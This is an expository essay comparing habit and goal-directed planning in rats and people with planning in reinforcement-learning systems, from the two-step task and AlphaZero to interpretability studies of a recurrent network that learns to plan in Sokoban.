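Habit depends on more than repetition. Habits form after much less training if the lever delivers rewards on an interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after a varying length of time, so pressing faster produces few extra rewards. A clear cue also promotes habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial, the rats responded to devaluation after one session of training but no longer did after six.

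Dickinson proposed that pressing is goal-directed when the animal still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much reward it gets, and habitual when it doesn't. A well-practised rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. An interval schedule weakens the link from the start. So, in his words, "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

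Brain damage also separates goal-directed action from habit. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to its outer part stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to its inner part are insensitive early in training. The first result is stronger evidence because the damage preserves an ability, whereas damage that removes sensitivity may simply have left the rat unable to use what it knows.

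### The search for habits in people

People also act on the current value of outcomes. In one experiment described by Dolan and Dayan, volunteers learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without rewards, they did less of the action that had earned that food.

Producing habits in people has been much harder. Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed in 2009. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, over either one day or three, and then ate their fill of one of them. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing, as Adams's rats had. But the result proved hard to repeat. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to induce habits, two of them in experiments that used a task very like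 Tricomi's. Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference.

Pool's and Gera's teams noticed that most of their volunteers, in both groups, hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspect instead that many of these people still wanted the food. The volunteers did not have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. They might also have stopped eating before they were full, or thought that the aim was to get a high score.

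Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money to make the loss of value easier to notice. Students pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which added equally to a payment of up to €15. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days and completed six times as many blocks of trials. The students then saw a message that one of the two treasures would now reduce their payment. They returned to the task and pressed the keys as they liked, with no rewards displayed.

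Again, the amount of training did not reliably affect how much the students reduced their pressing for the devalued treasure. A statistical analysis sorted the 107 students into two groups, 71 who clearly adjusted and 36 who adjusted less.

| Training | Students | Clearly adjusted | Adjusted less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 55 | 31 | 24 |
| Three days | 52 | 40 | 12 |

The three-day row shows half as many students who failed to adjust, when it should show more if practice had been building habits. Even that count overstates the evidence for habits, because most of the students labelled "adjusted less" still shifted somewhat towards the treasure that kept its value. A few never pressed for the devalued treasure during the test, but they were misclassified because they had pressed so little beforehand that there was hardly anything to reduce.

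Students who rated the devalued treasure as less unpleasant also changed their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams and found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the drop in a snack's appeal and the change in pressing. Weak devaluation probably accounts for some of the apparent habits. The correlations are modest, but a rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a snack, so the true relation could be stronger. The treasure experiment also changed both the kind of reward and the way it lost its value, and no group went through the original procedure. A warning about losing money may prompt people to think in a way that being full does not.

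People still seem to have habits but override them when they have time. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, volunteers practised giving a set response to each of four stimuli, for one session or for four days, and then had to change their response to two of them. When they had to answer very quickly, those who had practised for four days gave the old responses by mistake more often. This difference disappeared when they had a little longer to prepare.

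Other methods have had some success without relying on response timing. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had practised most and won most, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another.

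### A positive test for habit

The problem with the human experiments comes partly from the definition of habit. If a habit is any action that fails the tests for goal-directed action, researchers detect it by finding no difference between two groups, which can happen for many reasons. Balleine and Dezfouli mention animals that are confused or forgetful, or that cannot combine their knowledge of an outcome with their desire for it. In such cases a goal-directed process is operating, but poorly. The devaluation may also have failed, as it perhaps did with the snacks.

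Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for direct evidence that a stimulus was controlling a response. They gave 20 rats two levers and two signals. During one signal, a background noise with a steady light, only the left lever could produce sugar pellets. During the other, a clicking sound with a flashing light, only the right lever could. The pairing differed from rat to rat. The important feature of the design is that both levers earned the same pellets. In earlier experiments each lever had earned its own food, which tends to keep rats goal-directed. Here the pellet was equally associated with both levers and both signals, so a rat could not work out which lever to press just by thinking of the pellet.

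After six training sessions, half the rats learned to avoid the pellets through injections of lithium chloride, while the others received harmless injections of salt water. In the test without food, both groups mainly pressed the lever that matched the signal, and they pressed it about equally often. The rats with the aversion chose the right lever, so they were not confused. They also pressed less than the other group once pellets came back, which shows that the aversion had worked.

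A second experiment, with 23 rats, strengthens the case. In the last three training sessions, one signal became unreliable, with pellets available only half the times it appeared. Rats with the aversion later pressed less than the others during the unreliable signal, but not during the reliable one. So within a single session, the same rat pressed one lever to get a pellet and the other out of habit when the light came on.

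Part of the argument still rests on finding no difference, with only about ten rats in each group. Turner and Balleine raise the possibility that the injections spoiled the taste of the pellets but the rats were pressing to relieve hunger, in which case their behaviour could have been goal-directed. The second experiment makes this less likely, though one could argue that the unreliable signal made the rats pay attention to taste.

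### A link or a future event

Rats that have learned to press a lever entirely through reward can meet both criteria for goal-directed action, at least before long practice, and people under time pressure fall back on responses that no longer serve them. This makes it difficult to contrast people who look ahead with creatures that repeat what was rewarded. Training by reward does not determine whether the resulting behavior is goal-directed or habitual. However, a rat's brain can already learn what its actions cause before the training starts, so the rat's success does not show that reward could build that ability from nothing.

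It is less clear whether the rat thereby represents the future. The belief Heyes and Dickinson describe is that pressing causes access to food. This belief doesn't specify when the food will come, and a rat might hold it as a simple link from pressing to food. The rat also desires the food now. Devaluation doesn't test whether an animal can act for a future desire, as a scrub-jay would if it stored breakfast for a morning hunger it did not yet feel.

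Balleine and Dezfouli describe a simple mechanism that could meet the desire criterion. A stimulus calls up an act, the act calls up its outcome, and the animal's present liking for that outcome either releases the act or blocks it. Some of their evidence comes from rats trained to alternate strictly between two acts, each of which earned a different food. After the experimenters had let both acts die out, they gave the rats the first food without their having to act. The rats then performed the second act, which had always come next in training, rather than the act that had earned that food. They did so even when the food had lost its value, so it was working as a cue. But in related experiments the rats performed an act less vigorously when they no longer wanted the food it would earn, so the outcome also mattered as something to be gained by acting.

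In such a chain the rat represents a pellet, but nothing obviously marks the pellet as lying in the future. Researchers disagree about how much more goal-directed action requires. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* reserves the term "goal-directed" for agents that select and regulate their behaviour using internally generated representations of the outcomes they desire. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, by contrast finds "unnecessary theoretical overhead" even in the two criteria. Seligman and colleagues' minimal form of prospection, a conditional such as "If X, then Y", would include the link between pressing and pellets. On that reading the rat looks one step ahead, checking what an act leads to before performing it. A stored value would not allow this, but the experiments give the rat only one act and one outcome to consider.

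The better evidence that rats represent future events comes from mazes, which researchers had moved away from. At a fork, rats often stop and look back and forth between the paths. Rats that do this more tend to learn better, and they do it less as the route becomes familiar. The behavior disappears after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that contains cells which fire when the rat is in a particular place. While a rat hesitates at a fork, these cells can be active in patterns that Dolan and Dayan consider consistent with an internal exploration of where it might go. But they also note that learning what an action produces is distinct from learning that depends on the hippocampus. A rat might therefore pass both lever tests without the internal exploration it seems to carry out at a fork.

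## Planning with a model of the world

A rat that compares two paths at a fork without walking them has to know where each path goes and what it will find there. In reinforcement learning, this kind of knowledge is called a world model, and an agent that uses it to choose actions is called model-based. The model has two parts. The transition function, P(s′|s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the immediate reward the agent can expect from taking that action in that state. The agent can learn both by keeping track of where its actions led and what rewards followed.

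With these two functions, the agent can calculate the value of an action it is only considering. It uses the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, "max" picks the best action a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor. The value of an action depends on the values of the actions that could follow it, so the agent works forward through the model until the task ends or it stops searching.

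### When the food spoils

Suppose the left path leads to food, with a reward of 10, the right path leads to water, with a reward of 4, and γ is 1. After enough practice, a model-free agent goes left because it has stored a value of 10 for going left and 4 for going right. A model-based agent also goes left, but it works out the choice from what it has stored about where each path leads and what food and water are worth.

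The food then spoils, reducing its reward to 0, and the agents learn this somewhere else, much as rats in devaluation experiments learn to dislike a food with no lever present. The model-based agent uses the new reward in the equation, gets 0 for left and 4 for right, and turns right on its next visit. The model-free agent still has a value of 10 stored for left, and it can lower that value only by going left and getting a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value takes nine visits to fall below 4.

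A model also lets an agent evaluate actions it has never tried. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) conclude that agents that plan this way can prepare for the future as well as learn from the past. The drawback is that the computation required grows quickly with each further step.

As long as nothing changes, the two kinds of agent can be impossible to tell apart from outside. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* uses an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two tic-tac-toe programs play identically, although one searches through the possible continuations and the other looks up every move in a giant table.

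### Between stored values and search

Some agents fall between these two. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, a family of designs that learn a world model. A Dyna agent stores values and corrects them by prediction errors, as a model-free agent does, but it simulates some of its experience with the model. For each simulated step, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to generate a reward and a next state, and updates the stored value as if the step had really happened.

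In the example, a Dyna agent that learns about the spoiled food can take the left path nine times in simulation. When it next comes to the fork, it turns right. It chooses by comparing only two stored numbers, one of which reflects consequences that it predicted but never experienced. Someone who examined only the moment of choice would find no planning, because the planning happened earlier, during the simulation.

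People may do something similar. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people simulate outcomes when they choose, and also when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials.

Another intermediate design, the successor representation, stores predictions of which states will follow. It splits the value of a state into two parts:

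V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward in s′. For the left path, M is 1 for food and 0 for water, so the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. When the food spoils, its reward drops to 0, and the agent can recompute the value as 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0 without any search.

The successor representation does badly when the paths change. Suppose the food is still good, but experimenters rebuild the maze so that the left path ends at the water and the right path at the food. They let the agent discover this by starting it halfway along each path. The agent corrects its predictions for the halfway points. But at the fork it still predicts that the left path leads to the food, because it has not walked the whole path since the change. It goes left and gets water. A model-based agent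 would work out that the left path now leads from the fork, through the halfway point, to the water, and would go right.

Russek and colleagues (2017) complicate the evidence from rats in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They point out that an animal can pass devaluation tests using a learned successor representation, which may therefore underlie much of the behaviour that researchers have called model-based. They do not think it explains all of this behaviour, because there is some early evidence that animals can also cope with detours.

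Researchers have run a version of the rebuilt maze with people. In the method described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and choose between the two starting images. Someone planning with a full model would handle both changes equally well. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have had difficulty with changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts.

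Simulations in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* partly support this interpretation. Agents with a successor representation did better with changed rewards than with changed transitions, but only when they discounted later rewards steeply. Model-free and standard model-based agents never did, whatever their settings. People's difficulty with changed transitions is therefore stronger evidence that they use some kind of shortcut than that they use a successor representation.

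An agent with a successor representation stores what is likely to come next, so it does represent the future. But it does not plan, because planning requires forming a course of action and working out where it would lead. Kuperwajs and colleagues place the successor representation at one end of a continuum. Simulation one step at a time is at the other end, and simulation in larger chunks is in between.

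### AlphaZero and MuZero

The best-known RL systems of the 2010s planned explicitly. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. Its training began with records of human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned each game by playing against itself, with the results as reward.

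AlphaZero has a network that takes in a position and produces two things, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It doesn't simply play the most probable move. It uses the rules to simulate sequences of moves from the current position, hundreds of them for each move it makes. Every simulation follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position that the search has not yet covered. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of each move along the way. The score of a move is:

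average value + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. One move has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 80 tries, so its score is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. Another has a lower average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, but only 19 tries, so its score is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.65, and the next simulation explores it. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

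Learning and search improve each other. During training, the network learns to predict both the moves the search favoured and the results of the games, so the next search starts from better guesses.

MuZero, introduced in 2019, looks ahead using a model it has learned rather than the game's rules. The model predicts the rewards, values and good moves that would follow a series of actions. Training does not require the model's internal states to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and also learned to play Atari video games.

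These systems refute one version of the claim that reward-trained systems only repeat actions that were rewarded in the past. When AlphaZero faces a new position, its move depends on consequences that it calculates at that point and that no table of past rewards contains. However, engineers wrote the search procedure, so AlphaZero shows that a reward-trained system can plan without showing that training by reward can produce planning.

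Rusanen and colleagues stress that an RL planner's model represents future states of a "synthetic" environment, which the designers specify as part of the algorithm. How closely that environment matches the physical world depends on the application. For AlphaZero the match is nearly perfect because a game of Go consists of little more than its positions and rules. A robot reaching for a leaf needs a model that includes the leaf's size, location and distance from the hand.

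### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment to test whether people plan with a model or rely on stored values, in which the two methods lead to opposite choices. In the first step of each trial, a volunteer chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one second-stage state, here called pink, 70% of the time and to another, here called blue, 30% of the time. For option B, the percentages were reversed. In either state, the volunteer then chose between two further options and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout the experiment, so there was always something to learn.

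Trials in which a rare transition leads to a reward distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose someone picks A, which rarely leads to blue, but lands in blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because A came before the reward. A model-based learner learns that blue is rewarding and switches to B, which usually leads there.

The table shows the values after such a trial. All values start at 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, so the value of blue rises to 0.6. For example, the model-based value of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

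| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Model-based | 0.53 | 0.57 | B |

The 17 volunteers, who each completed about 200 trials, used both methods. They tended to repeat rewarded choices, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two methods, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. The volunteers varied a good deal, and only seven showed both effects individually.

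Akam, Costa and Dayan later showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), they simulated an agent that treats the place where it was last rewarded as a cue. It learns rules such as "after a reward in blue, choose B" through ordinary model-free learning. It switches to B after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would, but has no model of where A and B lead. Another of their agents, whose behaviour looks even more like planning, estimates which state is currently better and has a fixed response to each possibility.

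Finer analysis can distinguish these agents from planners. For instance, the agent that follows cues responds only to the last trial, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials. But researchers have to think of the alternative before they can test for it. Akam and colleagues were most concerned about animals, which need long training, though the problem may arise with people too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* notes that a distracting second task normally disrupts planning, but that after extensive practice people keep up the planner's pattern even with the distraction. They may have turned their plan into a routine. In an animal version of the task, that study occasionally reversed which option usually led where, so that no fixed rule would keep working.

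Volunteers also had little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials in the original task, the best simple model-free agent won on 55.8%, and guessing won on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found that planning brought no advantage. The 39% may therefore reflect the task more than people's ability to plan.

Feher da Silva and Hare argued that the task underestimates planning for another reason. In their own experiment, reward had effects that neither method could explain, and they suspected that the volunteers had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a physical cause for each event. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that the new instructions "eliminated all evidence of model-free learning". Their 2020 paper, *Humans primarily use model-based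 inference in the two-stage task*, also reports simulations in which agents that planned with a mistaken model appeared to combine planning with habit learning.

Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment and confirmed part of the result, that better instructions make people plan more. But rewards still directly affected choices, and this effect was stronger under conditions that helped people link a particular stimulus with a particular response.

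People plan much less when no one has explained the task to them. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave a simplified version of the task to 67 healthy volunteers without telling them how it worked. In the first session of 300 trials, their choices were model-free. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were using a model. Planning increased sharply once the experimenters explained the structure. Planning with a mistaken model does not explain the early choices well, because simulated agents that planned this way fitted them worse than the standard model-free agent did.

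Even in the first session, though, the volunteers had learned something about the transitions. They pressed the next key in about 399 milliseconds after a common transition, compared with 514 after a rare one. They were preparing to respond to the likely state before their choices took any account of it, so a person can have a predictive model without using it to plan.

These experiments don't support any fixed ratio of planning to habit in people. Most adults can plan in this task if someone explains it to them. When they have to work it out from rewards alone, most spend hundreds of trials repeating whatever was rewarded, which is the behavior the critics attribute to machines.

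### How people search

The two-step task requires very little foresight. Longer plans soon become unmanageable, because N choices with K options each give K<sup>N</sup> possible sequences, or 390,625 for eight choices with five options each. Researchers usually describe such planning as a search through a decision tree, in which each action branches into the actions it makes possible. They cannot observe the search directly, so they mostly infer it by testing which algorithm best predicts people's choices.

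Kuperwajs and colleagues review several ways in which people reduce the work of planning, such as looking less far ahead. In one experiment, disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen and volunteers traced a path through them, earning more for larger disks. Their paths suggested that they planned several steps ahead. When they had to limit their planning effort, they shortened the plan or updated it less often, rather than estimating the value of each step less precisely.

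People also prune, meaning they stop exploring a branch once it looks bad. In another experiment, volunteers considered several branches but dropped the unpromising ones. The best route included a large loss that made later gains possible. Pruning saves effort, but anyone who drops every branch that starts with a large loss will miss such a route.

A third method is to simplify the problem before searching. People break a task into subtasks, and they seem to build a mental model of it that leaves out details irrelevant to the choice.

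The model of 4-in-a-row that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe combines these methods. In the game, two players take turns placing tokens on a board of 4 by 9 squares, which allows about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three tokens in a line, and extends the most promising sequence of moves first. It prunes weak branches and overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive player would. Fits to people's moves indicate that experts search deeper than novices and miss fewer features.

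No theory yet describes step by step how people plan in chess. Some studies attribute expertise to recognising patterns, others to deeper search. Players do seem to use their thinking time sensibly. In an analysis of 12.5 million online games, they spent more time on positions where a deeper search would improve the move, and stronger players did this more.

People combine a short search with learned judgement, much as AlphaZero does, though they examine far fewer positions. According to one theory of human planning, "plan until habit", people search forward to a certain depth and then use a stored value for everything beyond it. If so, planning and habit are parts of a single decision, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two produced it.

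Brain recordings give some independent support for search. One example is the activity in a rat's hippocampus when the rat hesitates at a fork. Other recordings from the hippocampus show sequences that closely match the route the rat then takes. In people, researchers have detected rapid sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step. Kuperwajs and colleagues think the slower process is closer to the conscious experience of planning, but it is still unclear whether the two serve different functions.

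### The brain as a reinforcement learner

If people learn from prediction errors and also search a learned model, the brain may be a model-based reinforcement learner. Much of the evidence concerns the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal. On the standard account, this signal reaches the striatum, where a positive error strengthens whatever action came before it, and this doesn't require a model of the world.

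When Daw and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains during the two-step task, activity in the lower part of the striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. The model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. The researchers had expected this activity to follow model-free prediction errors even in volunteers who planned. The study had only 17 volunteers, and the scans measured blood flow, not dopamine itself. Still, the result suggests that the brain's learning signal draws on its model of the world and does not come from a separate habit system.

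The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a bolder version of the idea in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He thinks that evolution supplied the brain's learning algorithms and reward function, and that each person then learns a world model from scratch, along with how desirable the things in it are. In his view, planning means finding the course of action that the brain currently rates as most desirable.

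Byrnes compares reward to a demon that edits the planner's desires by simple rules, without understanding the world. If the planner gives a prospect 10 points of desire and it brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. The planner pursues what it now desires, which usually doesn't include reward itself. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts reward and comes to want candy. Later the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward, but because candy already predicts it, there is no prediction error left to create a desire for the signals.

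This account also explains how desires can change without new trials. Byrnes suggests that the brain predicts the bodily results of a plan, such as eating a lot of food, and that deeper brain structures weigh these predictions according to the body's current needs. The same plan therefore scores well when a person is hungry and badly when they are full.

Much of this is conjecture, and Byrnes presents it as a simplified picture. In the two-step experiments, volunteers learned a usable model far more readily from a few sentences of explanation than from hundreds of trials. This suggests that a theory of human planning also has to account for models that people get from one another through language, which Byrnes's picture leaves out.

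Even the modest version of the view changes the argument that people look ahead and reward-trained systems do not. It supports the third premise, that representations of possible futures guide human action, although experiments show that they do so only sometimes and over a limited number of steps. But the premise no longer helps to distinguish people from reward-trained systems. If reward shapes what people want and they still plan with a model, then a system can be both shaped by reward and guided by a represented future, and the second premise is false of people. Someone could reply that human foresight involves more than search, such as acting for reasons, but that would be a different argument.

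Engineers built planning into AlphaZero and, on Byrnes's account, evolution built it into the human brain, so neither had to discover it through reward. Byrnes contrasts such systems with networks trained by model-free methods, where planning "might or might not happen", depending on the details of the network.

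## Planning that arises from reward training alone

A network trained by a model-free method starts with no world model or search procedure, so if it later plans, the training must have produced the planning. Wang and colleagues reported an early sign of this in 2018. They used model-free RL to train a recurrent network that could keep learning after its weights were frozen, yet the network behaved in a model-based way.

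Brains may also use one learning process to build another. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice practised a task in which the better option changed from time to time. Over many sessions, they became better at adjusting from trial to trial. This improvement required a form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Expert mice could still learn within a session without this synaptic change. But the cells in this region tracked values, so the result is not evidence of planning.

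Behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning, because Akam and colleagues showed that simulated agents with no model of the task can produce a planner's pattern of choices in the two-step task. Agents built with the ability to plan can't show that reward training alone produces it. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that learns when planning is worth the time, but the researchers gave it the ability to imagine sequences of actions. The best evidence comes from a network without that built-in ability, whose internal workings researchers have since examined.

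### A puzzle with dead ends

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built the network at DeepMind and tested it mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. A program generated the levels, which were too varied for an agent to memorise the right move for each position.

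Earlier researchers had tried to produce planning through model-free training by giving the network the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree. Guez and colleagues used only standard components. Their network keeps a small set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move.

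After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of the test levels. A network that simulates future moves solved 84%, and one that mirrors a standard planning calculation solved 56%. But a large network with no recurrence solved 96%, so a high score does not prove that a network plans.

Guez and colleagues asked how to describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they defined planning by its effects. A planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. Their agent did all three, and it solved considerably more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move. They did not try to settle how the agent worked internally. But the claim that reward-trained systems only repeat what was rewarded is about how they work, and a large collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

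### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of an agent of the same design. They say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. It can predict these consequences without an explicit world model.

The agent trained for 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. It lost 0.01 points per move, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gained 10 for finishing the level. The reward did not depend on whether the agent predicted anything. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

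Bush and colleagues looked for plans using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies some of a network's internal numbers by weights and adds up the results. It can do little computation, so if it can predict the agent's future moves from those numbers, the network has probably already computed them. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square.

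The probes' scores range from 0 to 1, with both false alarms and misses lowering the score. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity scored only 0.40 to 0.42, even though their input included the neighbouring squares as well.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plan is more like a route on a map than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its next ten actions in order. Probes given a whole layer predicted these actions only a little better than probes given the board.

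The plan also improves while the agent waits. In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the arrows came to match its later behaviour better, although nothing on the board had changed. This is hard to explain if the agent only looks up a stored response to each position.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route for a box, then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed the target it planned to push a box to.

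### Redirecting the agent

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect behaviour by changing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and the start of the long route as the route to take. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box.

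The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

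The clearest result is in the bottom row, where changing the third layer redirected the box in about four levels out of five, while random changes almost never did. The random results for the agent's own route are less reliable. Their standard deviations are 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random changes worked quite often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the intervention also changed the rest of the plan, and the agent followed the new plan.

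The plans and the benefit of extra time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could decode well also solved more levels when given extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a similar network the benefit emerged within 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without a delay.

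### How the learned search works

Bush and colleagues thought the agent's method resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two meet. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, confirmed this by examining the weights of another network of the same design. They found that particular numbers in the network stand for particular moves. If the number for "push right" is high at a square, the agent will push right any box that reaches that square.

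The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It favours straight lines and tends to turn only when it cannot go on.
3. Where a route runs into an obstacle, the network assigns negative numbers. These spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.
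4. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights that extend the routes encode how each move changes a position. For example, the weights for "right" extend a route one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. The network uses this model to construct its plans, although no one built it in.

The network also keeps track of the order of events. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, it stores the later push in a separate set of numbers and moves it to the main set once the first box has passed.

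The network solves far fewer levels when its plan is erased. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, into 59 that carry routes and 37 that do not. When they stopped the route channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of route channels does not fully explain this difference, because disrupting a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

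This search evaluates plans less thoroughly than AlphaZero's, because it only drops routes that hit obstacles and lets stronger routes override weaker ones. But it drops a route because of where the route would lead, before making any of the moves, so it meets the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions in a modest form.

### What the Sokoban results leave open

The network's layout suits Sokoban unusually well, because the network has a set of numbers for each square and what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares around it. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this makes planning easier to learn, and they leave open whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment". Their method also requires researchers to guess which concepts an agent uses to plan, so failing to find evidence of planning would not show that the agent doesn't plan.

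Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in other networks. One with nine layers and no repeated rounds of computation solved 94.2% of new levels, and solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels when given extra time to compute. Another, with one layer and nine rounds, solved 84.9% of new levels, but extra time added only 0.8% on medium levels. A network with no recurrence also seemed to form routes and revise them from layer to layer, though in two of the four levels shown, it had not found a working plan by the tenth layer.

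The results were weaker in Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent has to eat food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probes that had worked for the agent's movements in Sokoban detected little. After some experimentation, the researchers could read out which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they couldn't tell exactly how the network represented this. They did not report an experiment that changed these plans to redirect the agent.

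### A theorem about general agents

Case studies like these cannot show how common learned models are. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), never change. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

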